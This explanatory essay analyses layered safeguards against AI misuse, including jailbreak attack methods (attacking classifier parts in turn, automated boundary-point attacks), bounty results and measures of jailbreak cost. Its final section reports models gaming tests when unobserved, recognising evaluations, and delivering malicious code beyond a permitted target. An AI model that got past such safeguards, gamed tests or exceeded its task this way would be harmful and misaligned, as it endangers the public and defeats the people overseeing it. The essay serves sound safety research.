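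These replies only partly answer the objection. A successful attack in an exercise proves that a site is vulnerable, but a failed one is evidence only that the site can stop attackers no better than the red team. That evidence is stronger if the team had six months and the full design than if it had a week and no documents, so some engineers have tried to rate protection in units of attacker effort.

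## Do the layers that guard AI models against misuse fail together?

AI companies can't look up how often people will try to misuse a new model, so, much as nuclear sites do, they put several layers of protection around it and employ red teams to attack them. They worry most about someone with little training using a model to help make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person would first need a jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of a class of forbidden requests, is more dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them.

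### The layers and when each one acts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, planned its safeguards as four layers, each designed to catch misuse that had got past the ones before it. A developer can use layers at every stage of a model's life:

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | Before the model exists | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model |
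| Account checks | Before the first request | Limit who can use the model, and for what |
| Refusal training | When a request arrives | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests |
| Input classifier | When a request arrives | Blocks harmful requests |
| Output classifier | While the model answers | Cuts off harmful answers |
| Monitoring across conversations | After several requests | Finds patterns that no single request reveals |
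| Bans | After detection | Remove the user |
| Patching | After someone finds a jailbreak | Changes the other layers so that the jailbreak stops working |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025, second key update) recommends combining safeguards in this way, but adds that sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time with ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 attempts would get through about 97% of the time. Monitoring and bans are therefore important even when the other layers stop most attempts.

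### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented layers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that score text for harmfulness. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write example requests and answers for each rule, translated and reworded the examples to add variety, and trained two classifiers on them. The input classifier scores the request. The output classifier rescores the answer as the guarded model writes it, and stops it if the score gets too high.

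Anthropic first tested a prototype in a two-month bug bounty with rewards for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for commercial use.

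An improved version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account on its website, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. (Anthropic later described this jailbreak as a result of its bug bounty, but the two-month bounty had found no universal jailbreaks.) The attackers' job was easier in some ways because an automatic grader showed them immediately whether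 an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't patch the classifiers during the week.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a random sample of prompts from the red-teaming:

| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded | Share of remaining attacks stopped by the added layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | |
| Refusal training | 14% | 13% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 86% |
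| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 75% |

The probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) in this LOPA-like table are about 0.87, 0.14 and 0.25. Each figure describes only the attacks that got past the layers above it, so the table doesn't show whether the layers fail independently. The prompts also came from people trying to beat the classifiers, many of whom had distorted their questions so much that even an unguarded model rarely gave a useful answer. Refusal training would probably do much better against people who asked directly for what they wanted.

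One apparent universal jailbreak in a bounty report turned out to be a software fault that let through a short stretch of text after the output classifier had flagged it. A classifier depends on the software that acts on its score, just as a pressure sensor depends on the valve it triggers.

### The 2026 successor

The 2025 design used two classifiers, one that checked only the request and one that checked only the answer, so neither could detect an exchange that was harmful only as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they next put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to screen all the traffic.

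In the final design, a probe does the screening, using a simple formula that turns the guarded model's internal activity into a score. The probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes that activity anyway. If the score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier also scores the conversation, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. During a month's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

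Red teams attacked all four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
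| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier and probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues measured all four designs on real traffic, as shown in the table, the refusal rate was only about a third lower than with the 2025 design.

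The evidence that the final design is more robust is weaker than it looks in the table. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Red teams spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. But participants in the bounty for the design with two classifiers in sequence hadn't found a fully detailed one either, and experts working outside the bounty later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

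In LOPA's terms, the probe and the exchange classifier are one layer with two parts, because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the probe sends 98% of attacks to the classifier, and the classifier blocks 95% of those, the system misses about 7% of attacks. If each part could block an attack by itself, and they failed independently, only 0.1% would get through. But the classifier would have to process about eighteen times as many exchanges, and each part's false refusals would add to the total.

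### Attacking the parts in turn

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that attacking the parts of a layered pipeline in turn raised the success rate from 0% to 71%. The researchers built the pipeline from publicly available models, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. They set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which made it stricter than any commercial service could be. Like the three layers that an attacker could break in 300 tries, these layers looked very strong together but were much weaker when attacked one at a time.

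McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same, whichever layer produced it. For example, the main model could write all of them. They also recommend running a request through every layer even after one has refused it, so that the response time doesn't show which layer refused. This should add little computation if the system refuses only a small share of its traffic. The main drawback is that honest users may find it harder to tell why the system refused a request and whether to reword it.

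Hiding which layer refused a request probably helps, but it isn't enough. When the researchers couldn't see this, their success rate was 33%. That attack also differed in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of identical refusals. It worked partly because attackers can practise on models that resemble the safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also advise developers to build their safeguard models from private data or an unreleased model, and not to publish them or closely related models. This matches the advice Saltzer and Schroeder heard from military engineers, to keep a design secret but not rely on its secrecy.

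The layers still gave some protection. Even the 71% was below what a simpler attack achieved against the same model with no classifiers.

### Shared weaknesses

Safeguards built from the same AI model might miss the same attacks. The prototype Constitutional Classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. But sharing a model also helps, because a jailbreak works only if the guarded model understands the request and the classifier doesn't recognise it as harmful. That is more likely when the classifier is less capable than the model it guards. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust.

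Shared training data is harder to justify. Anthropic trained the probe and the exchange classifiers on examples from the same process, which started from the constitution. If the constitution's writers left out a dangerous topic, every classifier trained on those examples could miss it. Engineers would call that a common-cause failure, with the omission as the root cause and the shared data as the coupling factor. Sharing the data also makes the omission easier to fix, because a developer who notices it can add a rule to the constitution and retrain all the classifiers.

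Whether layers fail together also depends on what each one reads. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of a probe and two classifiers on recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all three had been trained on similar data. The probe and one classifier together also let through fewer attacks than the two classifiers together, while using less compute. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's case for choosing layers that work by different methods. But the people who wrote these attacks hadn't been trying to fool a probe and classifier working together.

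Refusal training, the classifiers and the probe all depend on the text of a single conversation, so one well-chosen piece of text may defeat them all. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic had deployed. The attack set off a very large number of flags, which would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to monitor many requests together as well as judge each one.

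Such monitoring is a different kind of protection because it uses information that no single conversation contains, but it can still fail. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that judging similar requests as a group cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 0%, but that adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. The monitoring also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each request separately, and an attacker could deliberately raise that share. The researchers built the monitoring from general-purpose models, so a purpose-built system might stop more adapted attacks and block fewer harmless requests.

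Account checks don't depend on the wording of a request, so a jailbreak can't get past them. Bans are less independent than they look, because something has to trigger them. If the trigger is a classifier's flag, an attack the classifier misses won't lead to a ban either, just as two shut-off valves on one sensor both stay open if the sensor fails. Anthropic partly deals with this by running more powerful classifiers offline, where they can take longer than a live conversation allows. Anthropic also exempts some users from the real-time classifiers. Like a bypass in a chemical plant, an exemption has legitimate uses, but anyone who took over an exempt account would avoid those classifiers too.

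None of these studies tested all the layers together. The red teams mostly attacked classifiers and didn't face the patching and bans that a real attacker would, so their results may understate the protection of the whole system. The results also can't show how often an attacker who beats the classifiers would escape monitoring.

### Filtering the training data

A cleverly worded prompt can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts related to biological threats removed. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to clear some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions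 about dangerous biology, with no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on new data. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model could still answer a question if the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

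A second defence, circuit-breaking, covered that gap. It is extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, so the model answers badly even with the passage in front of it. Used alone, however, it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning, even on harmless encyclopedia articles. The two defences therefore helped each other:

| Defence | After fine-tuning | With the answer in the prompt | Both together |
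| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data filtering | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit-breaking | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Both defences | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The last column shows that the two defences don't cover everything, because fine-tuning undoes the circuit-breaking and filtering can't stop the model from using information that someone supplies. An analyst who tested each attack separately would miss this. The failure may matter less than it seems, since a person who already has the right passage may not need the model. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, which they expected to strengthen the filtering, but it gave no convincing benefit.

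The researchers tested small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and a determined attacker could fine-tune for longer. Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some examples of it to learn to avoid it.

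### What open-weight models lose

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic keep theirs on their own servers and let customers send requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. This lets outside researchers study and improve the model, and keeps control of the technology from resting with a few companies. It also removes most of the layers at once:

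| Layer | On the developer's servers | After someone downloads the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | Works | Still works, unless someone restores or supplies the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Works | The user can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Input and output classifiers | Work | The user can leave them out |
| Account checks and bans | Work | The developer has no account to check or close |
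| Monitoring across conversations | Works | The developer receives no conversations |
| Patching | Works | The user can keep the old version |

The classifiers, account checks, monitoring and patching all depend on requests passing through the developer's computers. Publishing the weights is a common cause of failure that disables all of them, however different they are in other ways. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifiers and monitoring, but an attacker can run a private copy instead. The attacker can then make any number of failed attempts without anyone noticing, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a serious weakness.

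Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect, so Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) pairs safeguards against misuse with security measures to protect the weights.

Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's layers can help. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to wait a year and download a model with similar abilities. Strong layers on the closed model would still gain time for other defences. The report's 2026 edition, as summarised by the research institute IISD, calls for defences that don't depend on which model an attacker uses, such as stronger critical infrastructure and institutions better able to respond to new threats.

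## Can safeguard strength be measured by the effort needed to defeat it?

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing company, rates safes by how long they resist skilled testers with named tools, not by a probability of failure on demand (PFD). A TL-15 safe resists tools such as drills and pry bars for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe resists a slightly larger set for 30 minutes. A TXTL-60 safe resists tools, cutting torches and explosives for an hour. The time counts only while a tool is working on the safe, so a real burglary would usually take longer. A jeweller whose alarm brings the police within 20 minutes can tell from the rating that a TL-15 safe may not be enough.

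The rating measures the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, in time, money, skill and access, and doesn't require an estimate of how often burglars will come. It suits safes because a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe still has a lot of drilling to do on the next. With software, most of the effort goes into finding a method that works, and repeating it may take seconds.

### Replacing time with effort

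Reliability engineers often measure a pump's reliability by its average time to failure. Time is a poor unit for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for ten years without a breach and still be easy to break into. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed using the effort needed to breach a system instead. They wanted to measure how well a system resisted attack, and complained that the security levels of the day reflected, at best, how extensive its safeguards were.

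In the simplest version of the idea, breaches come at a constant rate λ per hour of attack, and the chance that a system survives *e* hours of attack is

exp(−λ*e*).

If a breach takes 100 hours on average, the system survives a 10-hour attack 90% of the time and a 300-hour attack 5% of the time. To get a yearly rate of breaches, the owner multiplies λ, the rate of breaches per hour of attack, by the hours attackers will spend in a year. Engineers can try to estimate λ by testing the system, while the hours depend on what attackers want and what else they could attack.

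In practice, λ changes as attackers learn and owners make repairs, and one person's hour isn't equivalent to another's. In a follow-up of the same name, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, takes account of more than time. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score the effort that each one takes, which the standard calls attack potential. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method adds up points for five factors:

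| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | A day or less: 0 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Closely guarded: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

Suppose the easiest attack takes an expert (6) a month (4), with some restricted design documents (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 18 falls in the "moderate" band. The points are conventions, so an attack that scores 18 isn't twice as hard as one that scores 9. Smart-card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it from written instructions, because repeating it can take far less effort. Most published figures for AI models don't separate the two.

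### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got the first model to answer harmful biological requests, and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one that worked about equally well on the second.

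That is real progress, but the two figures measure different things. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a method that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new one. Someone who has the new method might need only minutes to use it on an unpatched copy of the second model. Each figure is also a single observation. If the time to find a jailbreak varies like the wait for a random event, one result of seven hours gives a 90% confidence interval for the average of about 2 to 136 hours.

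Xander Davies, whose team runs these tests, gives two more comparisons in a talk and calls time a "pretty rough metric" (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*):

| What AISI compared | Easier | Harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older and newer model, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological requests, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

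So the strength of a model's safeguards can vary with the type of request. A company that built classifiers to block biological requests may have left it almost as easy as before to get the model to answer other harmful requests. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and it attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their safeguards. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

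In February 2026 AISI also reported, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that its automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The attack raised the average score for answers to harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. A similar attack on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

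The $330 covers only running the attack. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The figure also excludes the cost of replacing banned accounts, because AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the queries raise a flag, the company bans an account after 100 flags, and a new account costs $10. The attacker would then need 2,200 accounts, raising the total cost from $330 to over $22,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences against this method.

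### A price in dollars

The research group FAR.AI has estimated the price of defeating the safeguards on several companies' models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining mostly public methods, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. In July 2026 they tried all 1,500 on four models, using harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks). They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

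| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculate what it would cost an attacker to find just one. Their attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that passes.

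Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a request costs two cents, one candidate in ten survives the first test, and one in 50 is a universal jailbreak. Each candidate takes 8 + (0.1 × 95) = 17.5 requests on average, so finding a universal jailbreak costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.02 = $17.50. An attacker who gave every candidate the full test of 103 requests would pay $103. The real calculation also raises the estimated cost when the successful attacks are minor variations on one idea, because a model with ten separate weaknesses is easier to break than a model with one weakness found ten times.

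The estimated price of breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on these choices. For cyberattacks, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $24 by the simple average, $206 for an attacker who tests in two stages, and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. Grok's weakest domain is cyberattacks by the simple average, but chemical weapons by the two-stage calculation, at $102. The order of the models stays the same, so the prices are better for comparing companies than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues warn that the price assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

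The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many attacks without success, the bound would be ten times higher, even though the models would be no stronger. The bound also applies only to this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including AISI's automated method.

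FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 as enough to get harmful information in every domain. The technical results don't support that, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests in any of the four models. Companies have worked hardest on safeguards for biology, and even the weakest models seem to have benefited.

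Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models and gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for an even chance of success against the Google model and about 49 against the OpenAI one. But Gray Swan gets its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so other people have already done the hard work of devising them. A successful attempt also isn't necessarily a universal jailbreak.

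### From effort to risk

A company that knows its safeguards take seven hours to defeat still doesn't know whether seven hours is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might work that out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It has five steps:

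1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need.
2. A red team tries to get the guarded model to answer them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer doesn't actually ban red-teamers, but adds the time that a ban would have cost them, as measured by a separate team.
3. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of causing the harm grows with the time invested, both without the AI assistant and with an unguarded version of it. Clymer and colleagues call this the time-cost curve.
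4. Experts estimate how many novices will try each year and how long they will persist before giving up, which is their willingness to pay.
5. The developer stretches the curve for the unguarded assistant by the evasion time from step 2, then combines it with the estimates from step 4.

The expected damage per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage done by a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, called its uplift.

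The numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices a year attempt some kind of attack, and each success would do $100 million of damage. The red team finds that it takes three months of evasion to get one month's worth of requests answered. Someone who persists for four months therefore gets as far as they would in one month with an unguarded assistant, and someone who persists for a year gets as far as they would in three months.

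| How long the novice persists | Novices per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With unguarded assistant | With guarded assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 5 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 3 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 12 months | 2 | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.13** | **0.95** | **0.15** |

The unguarded assistant would add $82 million of expected damage a year, and the guarded one adds $2 million. If the developer's limit is $5 million, the guarded assistant stays within it.

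The result is very sensitive to the red team's figure. Suppose someone finds a quicker jailbreak that cuts the evasion time for a month's worth of requests from three months to one. The novices who persist for four months then get two months' worth of unguarded help, and those who persist for a year get six. If that gives them a 3% and a 16% chance of success, respectively, the expected number of successes rises to 0.41 and the added damage to $28 million, making the uplift fourteen times as high as before.

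Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and say that some are false, though they think a developer can make each one conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, which is also what layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) assumes about demands. In the model, people can give up when the safeguards are too much trouble, but an easy jailbreak doesn't attract more people. Another assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails if everyone uses the same jailbreak.

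Comparing against a world without the assistant also causes problems when there are several companies. If a rival already offers an equally capable unguarded model, the existing damage in the example is $95 million, and a second unguarded model adds nothing. Two careless companies could each cite the other's model to claim that their own has no uplift. This worry is realistic given FAR.AI's prices, since an attacker who fails against one model can try another that costs a hundredth as much to break.

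### Why a red team's time can mislead

An attacker needs only the easiest method, which a red team may not find. If a red team defeats a safeguard in seven hours, the least effort needed is at most seven hours, and an attacker may know a method that takes ten minutes.

The effort needed to defeat the same model's safeguards can vary greatly between attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effort in computing operations for three kinds of attack on small open-weight models. The most compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate against the largest of three models in one family as against the smallest. For the least compute-intensive attack, the ratio was only 2.8. A developer who tested only the most intensive attack would have overestimated the benefit of the larger model about sevenfold. In another pair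 of models, additional safety training increased the computing needed for the least intensive attack by 16% but made the most intensive attack easier. The computing needed also varied up to about fivefold between types of harm within one model.

A company's red team is also much smaller than the public. If finding a jailbreak is mostly luck and takes 1,000 hours on average, a team that spends 100 hours will probably find nothing. But if a thousand strangers spend an hour each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and that person can post the method online.

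The next user then needs almost no effort. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a publicly available jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However long the jailbreak took to write, using it on the new model only required copying some text. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skilled attackers could get past the new model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

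Automation has a similar effect. AISI spent months on its method, but anyone with the finished program and accounts that escaped bans could run it for a few hundred dollars. A rating based on hours of human work can therefore become outdated as soon as someone writes a program to do that work. AISI withheld some details and the code for this reason. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that an attack prepared on one model sometimes works on another, so the attacker doesn't have to prepare it again, though in their test this succeeded for only 15% of requests.

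Skill makes a large difference too. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with three in four of the attacks the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's success rate was about 26 times that of the random attacks. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak. Testing with experts should therefore give a cautious estimate of the effort needed by novices working alone, but not by novices who can get a jailbreak from an expert.

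### Keeping the estimate current

Clymer and colleagues accept most of these points, so their plan requires the developer to keep updating the red team's result. The red team continues attacking after release. It can search the internet for jailbreaks, and it has money to buy them on black markets as a novice might. If someone posts a new method, the red team needs less time to evade the safeguards, and the estimated risk rises. The developer then has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

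Whether a month is soon enough depends on the harm. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to use the model's help. There would be no such delay for a harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests to cause, and the researchers say their safety case is hard to make for such harms.

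Fast patching increases the work needed to keep jailbreaking a model. Suppose a novice needs help on 60 consecutive days and takes seven hours to find each new jailbreak. With monthly patches, the novice needs two jailbreaks, or 14 hours of work. With daily patches, the novice needs 60, or 420 hours. This assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak and that each patch forces the novice to start again. AISI doubts that patches can force its automated method, which can generate new attacks, to start again.

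Bounties give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of sharing it. They also give a rough estimate of what a jailbreak costs to find. If a company offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for a year, finding one probably costs the people who tried more than that. An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence if few people know about it or if someone else would pay more. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice could afford.

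Current practice falls well short of this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and a co-author report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that both run bounties for those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They add that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. A month's grace period does little to get a jailbreak fixed if the company can spend that month disputing whether it matters.

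A developer can also allow for error by making every estimate pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring red-teamers who are more skilled than novices and own no shares in the company, and paying them well for success. The red team can also attempt the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real novice would need particular answers at particular times. But too much caution can raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason. In the worked example, a developer who assumed one month of evasion when the true figure was three would hold back an assistant that was well within the limit.

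## Does a misaligned AI system behave like an attacker or like a faulty component?

So far the attackers have been people who wanted to misuse an AI model. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2026, for example, several models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. If it fails the way a valve does, engineers can measure how often it fails and plan for that, but if it responds to the safeguards, they face the same problem that saboteurs pose to a chemical plant.

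### What would make an AI system strategic

An AI system would be a strategic hazard if it met three conditions:

1. It has an aim that the safeguards obstruct.
2. It knows something about the safeguards.
3. Its behaviour changes with that knowledge, in ways that serve the aim.

An AI system can behave strategically even when its aim is ordinary. Suppose developers train a coding agent to make programs pass their tests, and forbid it to edit the tests. An agent that edits them whenever that is the easiest way to pass breaks the rule whether or not anyone is watching. It becomes strategic if it edits the tests only when it expects nobody to check.

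An AI system can easily learn about the safeguards around it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which staff put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

It is much harder to show that a model's behaviour changes with what it knows. An experimenter has to alter what the model believes about the safeguards, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. A worn valve would behave the same, and so would a reckless agent, meaning one that pursues its task whatever the risk to others. Testers could therefore learn a good deal from a reckless agent's failure rate.

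### When the system can recognise a test

A proof test works because a stuck valve stays stuck when a technician tests it. An AI model, however, may detect a test from details of the task, and the result may then show only how the model behaves in tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour 1% of the time. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate of the 1% more precise without revealing the 10% rate in real use. If the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical, testers will see misbehaviour 0.1% of the time, and the model will look ten times safer.

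If a model behaves better on tests than elsewhere, its test score overstates how well it behaves in general. This is true whether the model is hiding an aim or has learned to be careful with tasks that look like tests.

A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may conclude that nothing it does there matters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for both kinds of recognition. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

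| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is doubtful for the opposite reason, since in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

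A low score can also mean that a model couldn't carry out the attack. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles, so GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

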